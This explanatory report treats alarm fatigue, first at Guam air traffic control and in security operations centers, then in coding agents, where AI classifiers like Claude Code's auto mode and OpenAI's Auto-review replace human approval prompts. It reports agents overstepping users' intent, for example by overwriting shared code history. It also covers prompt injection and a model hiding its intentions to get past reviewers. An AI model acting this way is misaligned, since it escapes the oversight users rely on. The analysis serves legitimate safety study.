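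The radio beam that normally guided aircraft down to the runway at the right angle was out of service for rebuilding, so the crew had to descend in steps. They had to stay above 2,000 feet until they reached one marker and above 1,440 feet until they had passed a radio beacon on the hill. The captain was tired and confused about whether the beam was working, and he went below both limits too early.

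The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had a system for catching this error, called the minimum safe altitude warning. It compares each aircraft's altitude with a stored map of the terrain. When an aircraft drops below a safe altitude, or the software predicts it will, the system alerts the controller with a sound and a message on the radar screen. The controller can then have the pilots warned.

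The FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers believed many of its warnings were false. The Guam control center asked for a change, the FAA's regional office approved it, and in 1993 FAA technicians developed software that suppressed every warning within 54 nautical miles. The new version went into operation in February 1995. It left warnings active only in a ring one nautical mile wide, which was less than 4% of the original area and far from the airport.

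FAA representatives described the change as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings. When the NTSB asked for documents that gave the reasons for the change, the FAA could not explain them specifically. The FAA's accident summary, *Boeing 747-300*, mentions only "reliability concerns".

The temporary change lasted two and a half years. In July 1995, FAA evaluators noted the restriction in a report on the Guam center but listed it as information requiring no action, because the agency had no established policy on how to operate the system. An update in April 1996 kept the restriction, and the next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it.

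Nothing in the controllers' daily work would have reminded them either. The Guam system was silent for almost every aircraft, but a fully working system would also have been silent as long as every aircraft was at a safe height. When a hospital widens its alarm limits, by contrast, the remaining alarms still show that the monitor works.

Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored full coverage, with settings adjusted to reduce false warnings. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes. This is far fewer than the 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the San Francisco intensive care units, and it suggests that false warnings could have been reduced earlier without cutting coverage.

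### Sixty-four seconds

FAA staff and NTSB investigators simulated the flight with the system's original settings. The warning would have gone off at 01:41:22, about 64 seconds before the crash, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet.

The warning would have sounded at the control center, where the controller had already handed the flight to the airport tower but was still responsible for watching it. He would have had to alert the tower controller, who would have had to radio the crew. The center's controller was on a call with a colleague in Oakland from 01:41:14 to 01:41:30, so the alarm would have interrupted it. The NTSB still concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for both controllers to pass on the warning and for the crew to avoid the hill.

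A second altitude warning was working that night, on the center's long-range radar display. It used one minimum altitude for the whole approach, so it gave no alert when the aircraft went below the higher limits along the way. It flagged the flight silently, six seconds before the crash, and the controller was not watching. The flag would count as a hit in a tally of hits and misses, although it came too late to help.

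It is less certain that the crew would have responded well to a warning from the tower. The aircraft had its own ground warning system, which called out heights during the descent. Twelve seconds before the crash it announced "minimums", the height at which pilots must see the runway or climb away. The NTSB calculated that a climb at that moment would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. Three seconds later the system warned that the aircraft was sinking too fast, and the first officer replied that the rate was okay. He called for a climb about six seconds before the crash, and the captain began to climb two seconds later. A tower warning would have come much earlier and been harder to misread than a height callout, but this crew had already failed to act on several warnings.

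The NTSB named the captain's poor briefing and flying of the approach as the probable cause, along with the other two crew members' failure to check him. It listed the FAA's deliberate restriction of the warning and poor management of the system as contributing factors. It also wrote that the FAA's two evaluations were chances to fix the system, and that fixing it could have prevented the crash.

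Restoring the warning did not ensure that it reached the right person. In September 1999, an FAA representative reported that the Guam tower was receiving the audible alarms, but the following month the agency confirmed that it wasn't. The tower had the equipment, but the alarm sounded there only if the control center transferred responsibility for the aircraft's electronic data, which it did not do. The FAA apparently learned of the problem only because the NTSB kept asking. On October 24, more than two years after the crash, the FAA set the alarms to sound in both the tower and the center.

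### Controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

One argument for restricting a warning, as the Guam center did, is the "crying wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for this effect in real traffic in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). They studied a different warning, the conflict alert, which warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow.

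The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, how long this took, and whether the two aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to true alerts no less often and no more slowly than controllers elsewhere, which suggests that false alerts had not worn down their trust. Aircraft did not come too close more often at those facilities either.

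Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert went off. Controllers watch the traffic themselves and can see many conflicts developing, so their response didn't depend on whether they trusted the alert.

The study is limited evidence that false alerts do no harm. It compared only five facilities, which may also have differed in traffic and staffing. More than half of the alerts were true, whereas about 11% of the alarms from the hospital monitors in San Francisco were. Alerts also matter most when the controller hasn't already noticed the problem, as at Guam, and an average over all alerts shows little about how controllers respond in those rare cases.

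Other air traffic systems have had much lower precision. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum safe altitude warnings at en-route control centers were nuisances, based on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. This method could count an alert as a nuisance when the danger was real but the controller ignored it.

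*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a conflict alert system for upper airspace in West Africa. Experts judged 313 of its 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. The controllers received only about one alert a day, so they had time to check each one, but they would have seen a true alert only about once every five or six months.

### Axelsson's argument about rare attacks

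Security staff face a lower base rate than controllers. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes a hypothetical small organization with a few dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million would belong to an attack. One security officer, who probably has other duties, would read the alarms.

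If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the intrusions, that share falls only to 58%. Axelsson thought that if a security officer had to deal with 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, nobody would care when an alarm went off.

He expected faster computers to make the problem worse, because they write more records while the number of attacks is unlikely to grow as quickly. He also believed the officer would learn to ignore alarms if precision was low, even when there were few enough to investigate them all.

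Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had tested this in intrusion detection. He relied on research from power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device before half of its alarms are false. Almost half of the alerts in the 2009 study of air traffic controllers were false, and the controllers kept responding. But controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, while a security officer can't read a million log records a day and depends on the detector to know where to look.

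Axelsson also calculated how often a detector's silence is correct. In his example 99.998% of the records are harmless, so silence is correct about that often even if the detector catches nothing. He saw no problem in this, but it also means that users can hardly notice when a detector has stopped working. The restricted warning at Guam was similar, because its silence was nearly always correct.

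Unlike bad weather or a failing heart, an attacker can exploit alarm fatigue. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are less likely to react if the burglar sets it off.

### What analysts call a false positive

Larger organizations have a security operations center, a team of analysts who examine alerts from many detection tools. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 publications on how to manage these alerts. It cites industry accounts of detection rules that produce hundreds to thousands of alerts per shift, and a measurement at one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who examined 100 alerts a day would see one linked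 to a real attack about once every 100 working days.

Analysts call most of the rest false positives. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of analysts' views of security alarms, so the number in its title should not be read as a measured rate. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the analysts felt that constant false positives made their decisions worse.

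Some false positives are reports of events that did not happen. Others, like many hospital alarms, are non-actionable because the rule correctly detects something harmless. For example, a rule that flags anyone who copies thousands of files at night might flag an administrator making a backup.

The rule already detects copying perfectly, so making it more accurate would not prevent this alarm. It lacks the information that a backup was due. Switching off the rule would also hide a thief who copied the same files in the same way. Giving analysts more context with each alarm is safer. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that alarms analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and improve decisions.

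In the field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations center real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a true security problem in 83% of cases, but they could rarely give a correct justification.

The 83% figure depends on the mix of alarms in the test. The missing justifications are more worrying, because a supervisor could use them to tell whether an analyst had examined an alarm or dismissed it by habit.

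According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face a constant stream of useless alerts cope by writing blanket suppression rules, skimming for high-severity alerts or relying too much on the tool's severity scores. These shortcuts save time, but an attacker who knows which alerts a team suppresses, or who keeps each step of an attack at low severity, can go undetected.

### Machine triage of security alerts

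The alternative is to let software filter the alerts first, passing some to analysts and suppressing the rest. A harmless alert that gets through takes an analyst a few minutes, but suppressing a real one may let an attack continue. Designers therefore limit the share of real threats the filter may suppress, then suppress as many alerts as they can within that limit. Ndichu and colleagues report that the limit is typically under 2%.

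Several systems have produced large reductions in their tests:

| System | Test | Reported result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert filter, 2021 | one organization's operations center | caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts, with a false alarm rate of 0.001% | a single organization, with data that others cannot check |
| Combined filtering and response system, 2023 | a company's logs | 53% fewer false positives | no test over a longer period |
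| DeepCASE, 2022 | real company data and synthetic data | 90.5% less work for analysts, with risk underestimated in under 0.001% of cases | needs labeled examples to start, and attackers might insert misleading events |
| Microsoft Security Copilot, 2023 | 149 novice analysts | 26% faster and 7% more accurate | Microsoft tested its own product, unblinded and without peer review |

DeepCASE groups alerts that followed similar sequences of events, so an analyst can judge a whole group at once. A mistaken judgment then applies to the whole group.

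Filtering out most alerts may still leave precision low. Suppose a center receives 10,000 alerts a day and one of them is real, which matches the measured 0.01%. A filter that removes 90% of the alerts leaves 1,000, of which one is real. To make one alert in ten real, the filter would have to remove 99.9%. If it also loses 2% of real threats, it hides one real attack from analysts about every seven weeks.

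Many filters learn from analysts' past decisions, so they have the same weakness as the prescribing software that learns from doctors' overrides.

In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues graded the evidence by how realistic each test was. Only a small share of their 87 core studies tested a system in a working operations center. Two of the strongest results in the survey's table come from a group led by Ban, one of the survey's authors, although coauthors without a conflict of interest graded those studies. Research on linking separate alerts into one attack relies heavily on a few public datasets, and 9 of 11 representative studies used the same family of datasets from a US defense program. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that fully supports tests of alert ranking, because none combines analysts' verdicts with details of their investigations over a long period.

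Tests can also overstate how well a filter works. Ndichu and colleagues cite research showing that results look better when the training data include alerts from after the test period, which a filter in real use could never have seen. Attackers also adapt, and few studies of working filters report any defense against attacks deliberately made to look harmless.

In the published field evidence, language models have mostly helped analysts understand alerts. Over ten months, 45 analysts at one organization sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, about seven per analyst per month, most often asking it to explain a command. The Microsoft trial also used GPT-4, so neither study shows what newer models can do.

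An agent that investigates alerts on its own is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the files and messages the agent reads. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. They also found no formal, auditable way to use analysts' verdicts to adjust a detector's settings without letting alert suppression gradually spread or giving attackers a blind spot they can control.

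## Approval prompts in coding agents and the automatic reviewers replacing them

Ndichu and colleagues found too little evidence to justify letting software make security-critical decisions alone, but makers of coding agents have begun to allow it. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files on a developer's computer, run commands and connect to other services until it has finished a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex used to rely on the user to approve risky actions one at a time. Both companies now offer a second AI model that decides in the user's place.

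### Permission prompts and standing permissions

Claude Code originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands. It asks the user when an action would go beyond those limits, for example by reaching the internet.

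A permission prompt is a flag from a crude detector. The detector flags actions by type, regardless of how suspicious they are, so a command that reformats code can trigger the same prompt as one that deletes a database. Nearly all the flags are therefore false alarms.

The prompts also give the user little to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of them show a raw command on a single line, while more informative displays, such as a preview of the changes to a file, appear with other kinds of request. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The same paper examined 290 user reports and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the agent was acting under automatic approval, which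 some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

Many users have set up standing permissions to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. It is unclear whether these two figures refer to all users or only to those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. OpenAI's staff also found that a sizable minority of their colleagues let every command beginning with "python" run outside the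 sandbox.

Like the restricted altitude warning at Guam, a standing permission keeps the detector silent whether or not anything is wrong.

### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which earlier reported 93%. The company takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click without reading. They may, but the approval rate alone can't show this, just as an override rate can't show whether doctors read their drug alerts. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it examines.

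Anthropic supports its reading by pointing out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people do push back when asked about something larger. But users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different approach or noticing a missing detail, and rejection is the normal way to ask for those changes. Once they have agreed to a plan, approval is the only sensible answer to most of the commands that carry it out, so even perfectly attentive users would reject more plans than commands.

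Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The researchers recommend that tools not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may come from fatigue. For example, a tool that offers standing permission after the tenth approval could lock in a choice the user made because they were tired.

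Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%). Like nurses, developers pay somewhat more attention to the more serious requests.

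Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people also approved six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. But developers who habitually looked at line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code approved four types of action more carefully, including destructive commands.

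The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and the researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, 251 of them because the respondents had finished too fast. The survey shows that approval without close review is common, but not how many dangerous actions get through as a result.

### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic tried to measure this before it changed Claude Code's default to auto mode, in which a classifier (here, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action) replaces the permission prompts. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

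For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, since only the displayed text had changed. The classifier then judged the same commands.

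The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
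| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

This is one of the few direct measurements of a reviewer catch rate in this report, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance. Several features of the study could still have exaggerated it. Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result in the article that announced the new default. The testers worked in a throwaway environment, so they lost nothing by approving a command that would wipe a folder, whereas a developer could lose their own work. The testers may also have assumed that the study's designers had made everything safe. However, people who know they are being watched tend to take more care, which would have raised the testers' rate.

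The decline over a session looks like alarm fatigue, but it could also come from differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't report assigning testers at random to short or long sessions. In an hour, a tester who reads every prompt might get through 25, while one who clicks through without reading might get through 60. The group with more than 50 earlier prompts would then contain mostly testers who click through, and they would have missed the dangerous command just as often at the start. Placing the dangerous prompt at a random position in sessions with a fixed number of prompts would separate the two explanations.

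Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would account for only a small part of the misses. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before many prompts had accumulated. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts after months of seeing them, failed to understand the commands, or not cared. Giving them a break every 50 prompts would have raised the catch rate to about 17% at best.

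The experiment also scored only dangerous commands, so it measured missed dangers but not false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, found the case against constant prompts convincing but noted that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who work on live databases may be more likely to keep manual approval. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flag auto mode sessions more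 readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm falls even though no harm has been prevented.

### The classifier's false alarms and misses

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without the classifier's review. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because developers can undo those edits with version control. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step, and can allow it.

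The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic also tested a version that saw only the actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted and either an employee refused the action or someone noticed it afterwards.

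| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only clear flags that the first has raised, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. Anthropic accepted about two and a half times as many misses to remove 95% of the false alarms. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also leave out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

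Even a 0.4% false alarm rate would be too high if each false alarm stopped the agent, because a task with 500 harmless actions would have an 87% chance of at least one interruption. Auto mode avoids most of this paralysis. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. It stops and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

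This makes the blocks hard to interpret, though. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, sessions of about 26 harmless actions each would produce the same figure.

### When consent is the unclear concept

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the project's shared history. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user had not mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

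This is a small case of splintering. In routine work, a user who agrees to a goal also agrees to the steps that reach it, so "the user consented" covers both. When an agent picks a step the user never imagined, the user has agreed to the goal but not to that step. Whether consent means agreeing to the goal or to the steps makes no difference in routine cases, but the two readings lead to opposite answers about the overwritten history.

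Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 prompts of this kind, in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't examine. But even on the 160 actions it did examine, its miss rate was 70.3% and its false alarm rate was 31.9%.

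Ji and colleagues note that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the tasks were ambiguous by design. They also tested an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed. Still, both kinds of error rose together, which a shift in the threshold can't explain. The classifier must have been much worse at telling good actions from bad ones when the instructions were ambiguous. A low false alarm rate on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how a detector behaves when a concept has become unclear.

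Asking users to state their wishes in advance may not help. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. In most cases of overreach, a person had explicitly approved the action when it came up.

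Better evidence can help when a reviewer lacks information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command to delete old build files and rebuild a program can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. They built 102 tasks in which a requested tool did hidden damage, and paired each with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that sees only the text of the request and command cannot tell the two apart.

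The Caper system first runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records the changes, and shows a summary to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the copy.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| AI reviewer that reads the full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
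| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer that read only the conversation reduced harm by suspecting almost everything, so it also blocked most of the harmless work. Predicting the effects reduced harm further but not false alarms, because the reviewer remained unsure. Observing the effects reduced both harm and false alarms. The researchers designed both Caper and these tasks, and they ran each task once. They also used a different company's model as the classifier in auto mode, so the 62.7% doesn't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. Caper can't undo effects outside its copy, such as a message already sent. Observing an effect shows only what a command does, so the reviewer must still judge whether the user would have agreed to it.

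### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. When Codex wants to leave the sandbox, a separate AI agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact, then approves or denies the request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the roles are separate because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, so it tends to treat a permission boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer's only job is to judge the request.

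In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and in the other three cases it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. At two minutes each, reading them would take 24 hours, compared with six minutes for the three that reached the user.

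The team reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This is a usable measure of friction but a weak measure of false alarms, because some of the 0.9% that Auto-review denied may have been dangerous requests that users approved by rote. To measure misses, the team had to invent cases, because ordinary traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting something irreversibly or weakening a security setting.

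Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review guarantees nothing and that the proportions in the snapshot depend on the setting. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it misses harmful actions inside the sandbox. If a user asks Codex to "remove the old results" and the agent deletes the only copy of this year's data from the project folder, Auto-review does not check the deletion. The researchers add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make its requests look harmless. For that they recommend additional methods, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

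### A filter in front of the person

An automatic reviewer can also filter flags before a person sees them. The detector that makes 10,000 decisions a day sent its human reviewers about 504 flags a day, of which 4.5 were real. If a filter removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real breakdowns, the human reviewers would get about 29 flags a day, and about one in seven would be real. The filter would also remove roughly one real breakdown every two days.

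Whether that loss is worth it depends on how much better the reviewers do with fewer flags. If they caught 13.6% of the real breakdowns among 504 flags, they would stop 0.6 a day. If they caught half of those among 29 flags, they would stop two a day. In general, a filter that keeps a share k of the real breakdowns increases the number stopped if it raises the reviewers' catch rate by a factor of more than 1/k. For k = 90%, the catch rate has to rise by only about 11%, for example from 13.6% to 15.1%. A filter that keeps half would have to more than double the catch rate.

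Auto mode and Auto-review go further than this, because they approve actions without showing them to anyone. The user sees only some of the actions that the reviewer has blocked, and can choose only whether to overrule it. A user who approves these by rote lets through actions that a reviewer has already judged dangerous, rather than a random sample of mostly safe commands. Anthropic has therefore designed auto mode's classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the organization. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

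### A code reviewer that chooses precision

In the survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. OpenAI trained a version of Codex to review proposed code changes and comment on possible bugs. These comments don't block the change, and the author can act on them or ignore them.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave up some of their code reviewer's recall (hit rate) to get higher precision. They argue that defenses often fail because users find them too slow or noisy and stop using them.

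Their rule for when a comment is worth making is that this quantity should be as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The author of the code has to check the comment whether or not it is right, so the verification cost always applies. The benefit arrives only if the comment is correct, and the false alarm cost only if it is not. Setting the quantity to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worthwhile:

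P(correct) = (verification + false alarm) / (saved + false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage through distraction and lost trust. A bug that would take an hour to fix later is then worth mentioning if the reviewer is at least 21% sure. For a bug that would take ten hours, 2.5% is enough. A spelling mistake that would waste one minute isn't worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes longer. The team gives a similar example of a typo in someone's private research notebook.

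The formula treats each comment separately, but research on hospital alerts suggests that the damage from a false alarm depends on how many came before it. A developer who has just dismissed twenty wrong comments may skip the twenty-first, and the false alarm cost has to include that loss. If a bug could cause a catastrophe, the cost saved is so large that even a warning that is very unlikely to be correct is worth making. Putting precision first is sensible for ordinary bugs, which are mostly what this reviewer deals with.

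OpenAI sets the balance through instructions, which users can adjust. These can range from reporting only the most critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines. OpenAI also gave its reviewer access to the whole project and the ability to run the code, which helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

When the reviewer comments on a code change at OpenAI, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. As a rough estimate of precision, this is far higher than the 12% for Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. The estimate is rough because an author can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and making the change takes little effort when Codex does it. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The team measured recall on bugs that an earlier version had reported and people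 had confirmed, which leaves out any bug the earlier version missed.

### Over-sensitive checks in training

OpenAI also uses automated checks to score its coding models' attempts during training, where the team puts catching mistakes first and accepts many false alarms. No person reads the individual verdicts, so the false alarms don't cause alarm fatigue. The checks can also use extra information about each task, such as exactly what a correct solution has to do, so they don't have to infer what the developer meant. Real projects often come with incomplete instructions and their own conventions, so a reviewer there will mistake many deliberate choices for errors.

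Using one checker for both purposes could undermine both, according to Trębacz and colleagues. A model trained too hard to satisfy an over-sensitive check may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code that frustrates users. False alarms in training don't tire anyone, but they can still make the resulting model more cautious. This paralysis appears later, in the model's behavior, so a log of flags would not reveal it.

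### Shared blind spots

One objection to automatic review is that the writer and the reviewer may make the same mistakes. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. It found that the reviewer caught a consistently smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in code written by people, and that this share fell faster for Codex's code when the reviewer had less computation to work with. Code authors also acted on a smaller share of its comments on Codex's code, 46% compared with 53% for code written by people. The model may miss the kinds of error it makes, or the bugs that remain in its code may just be harder to find. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both, and acknowledges that it has no clean, direct way to measure whether the model is learning to get past its own checks.

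The counts from Anthropic's experiment offer little support for treating people as an independent check on the classifier. Testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the two kinds of reviewer failed independently, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. Apparently the commands the classifier missed were also less obviously dangerous to people. Requiring both to approve every action would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Developers working on their own systems might add more, since the testers had no stake in the outcome. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

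Using a reviewer model from a different company may also help little when the reviewer lacks information. In the test with harmless twins, one company's model judged another company's agent and still let most of the damage through.

### People who lose the ability to judge

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object to how companies have designed human oversight as well as to its removal. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practices, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case the system can't handle. They argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention, critical thinking and subject knowledge that oversight needs.

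Cutting the questions from 720 to three makes it easier for a person to pay attention to each one but gives them less practice. The three remaining cases are probably harder than average. The person who answers them has not followed the other 9,997 actions and, after years of this, may no longer know the system well enough to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training rewards such requests, which make careful review even less likely. A company that treated the 97% approval rate as evidence of good behavior would be training the model on its users' habits. The paper presents this as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

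Their case for declining skill rests partly on people's accounts of their own experience and on studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a language model. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while the work is under way. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. They doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that users rarely read explanations closely and sometimes trust a system more because it offers one, even when the system is wrong.

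Many of their remedies could be used alongside an automatic reviewer. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, approve a completed unit of work instead of each step, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Organizations could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's experiment did this once, with hired testers. Doing it regularly would measure the reviewer catch rate directly, which approval rates can't do. Ten planted errors would almost always be enough to tell a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 14%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is also workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to rate employees, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to improve it.

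## Filters for biological and cyber requests, and the harmless work they block

The automatic reviewers in coding agents check whether an agent is doing what its user wants. AI companies run other filters to check whether the user wants something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly blocked a great deal of harmless work because misuse of its model in biology could be catastrophic.

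The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Anyone who makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The researchers who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

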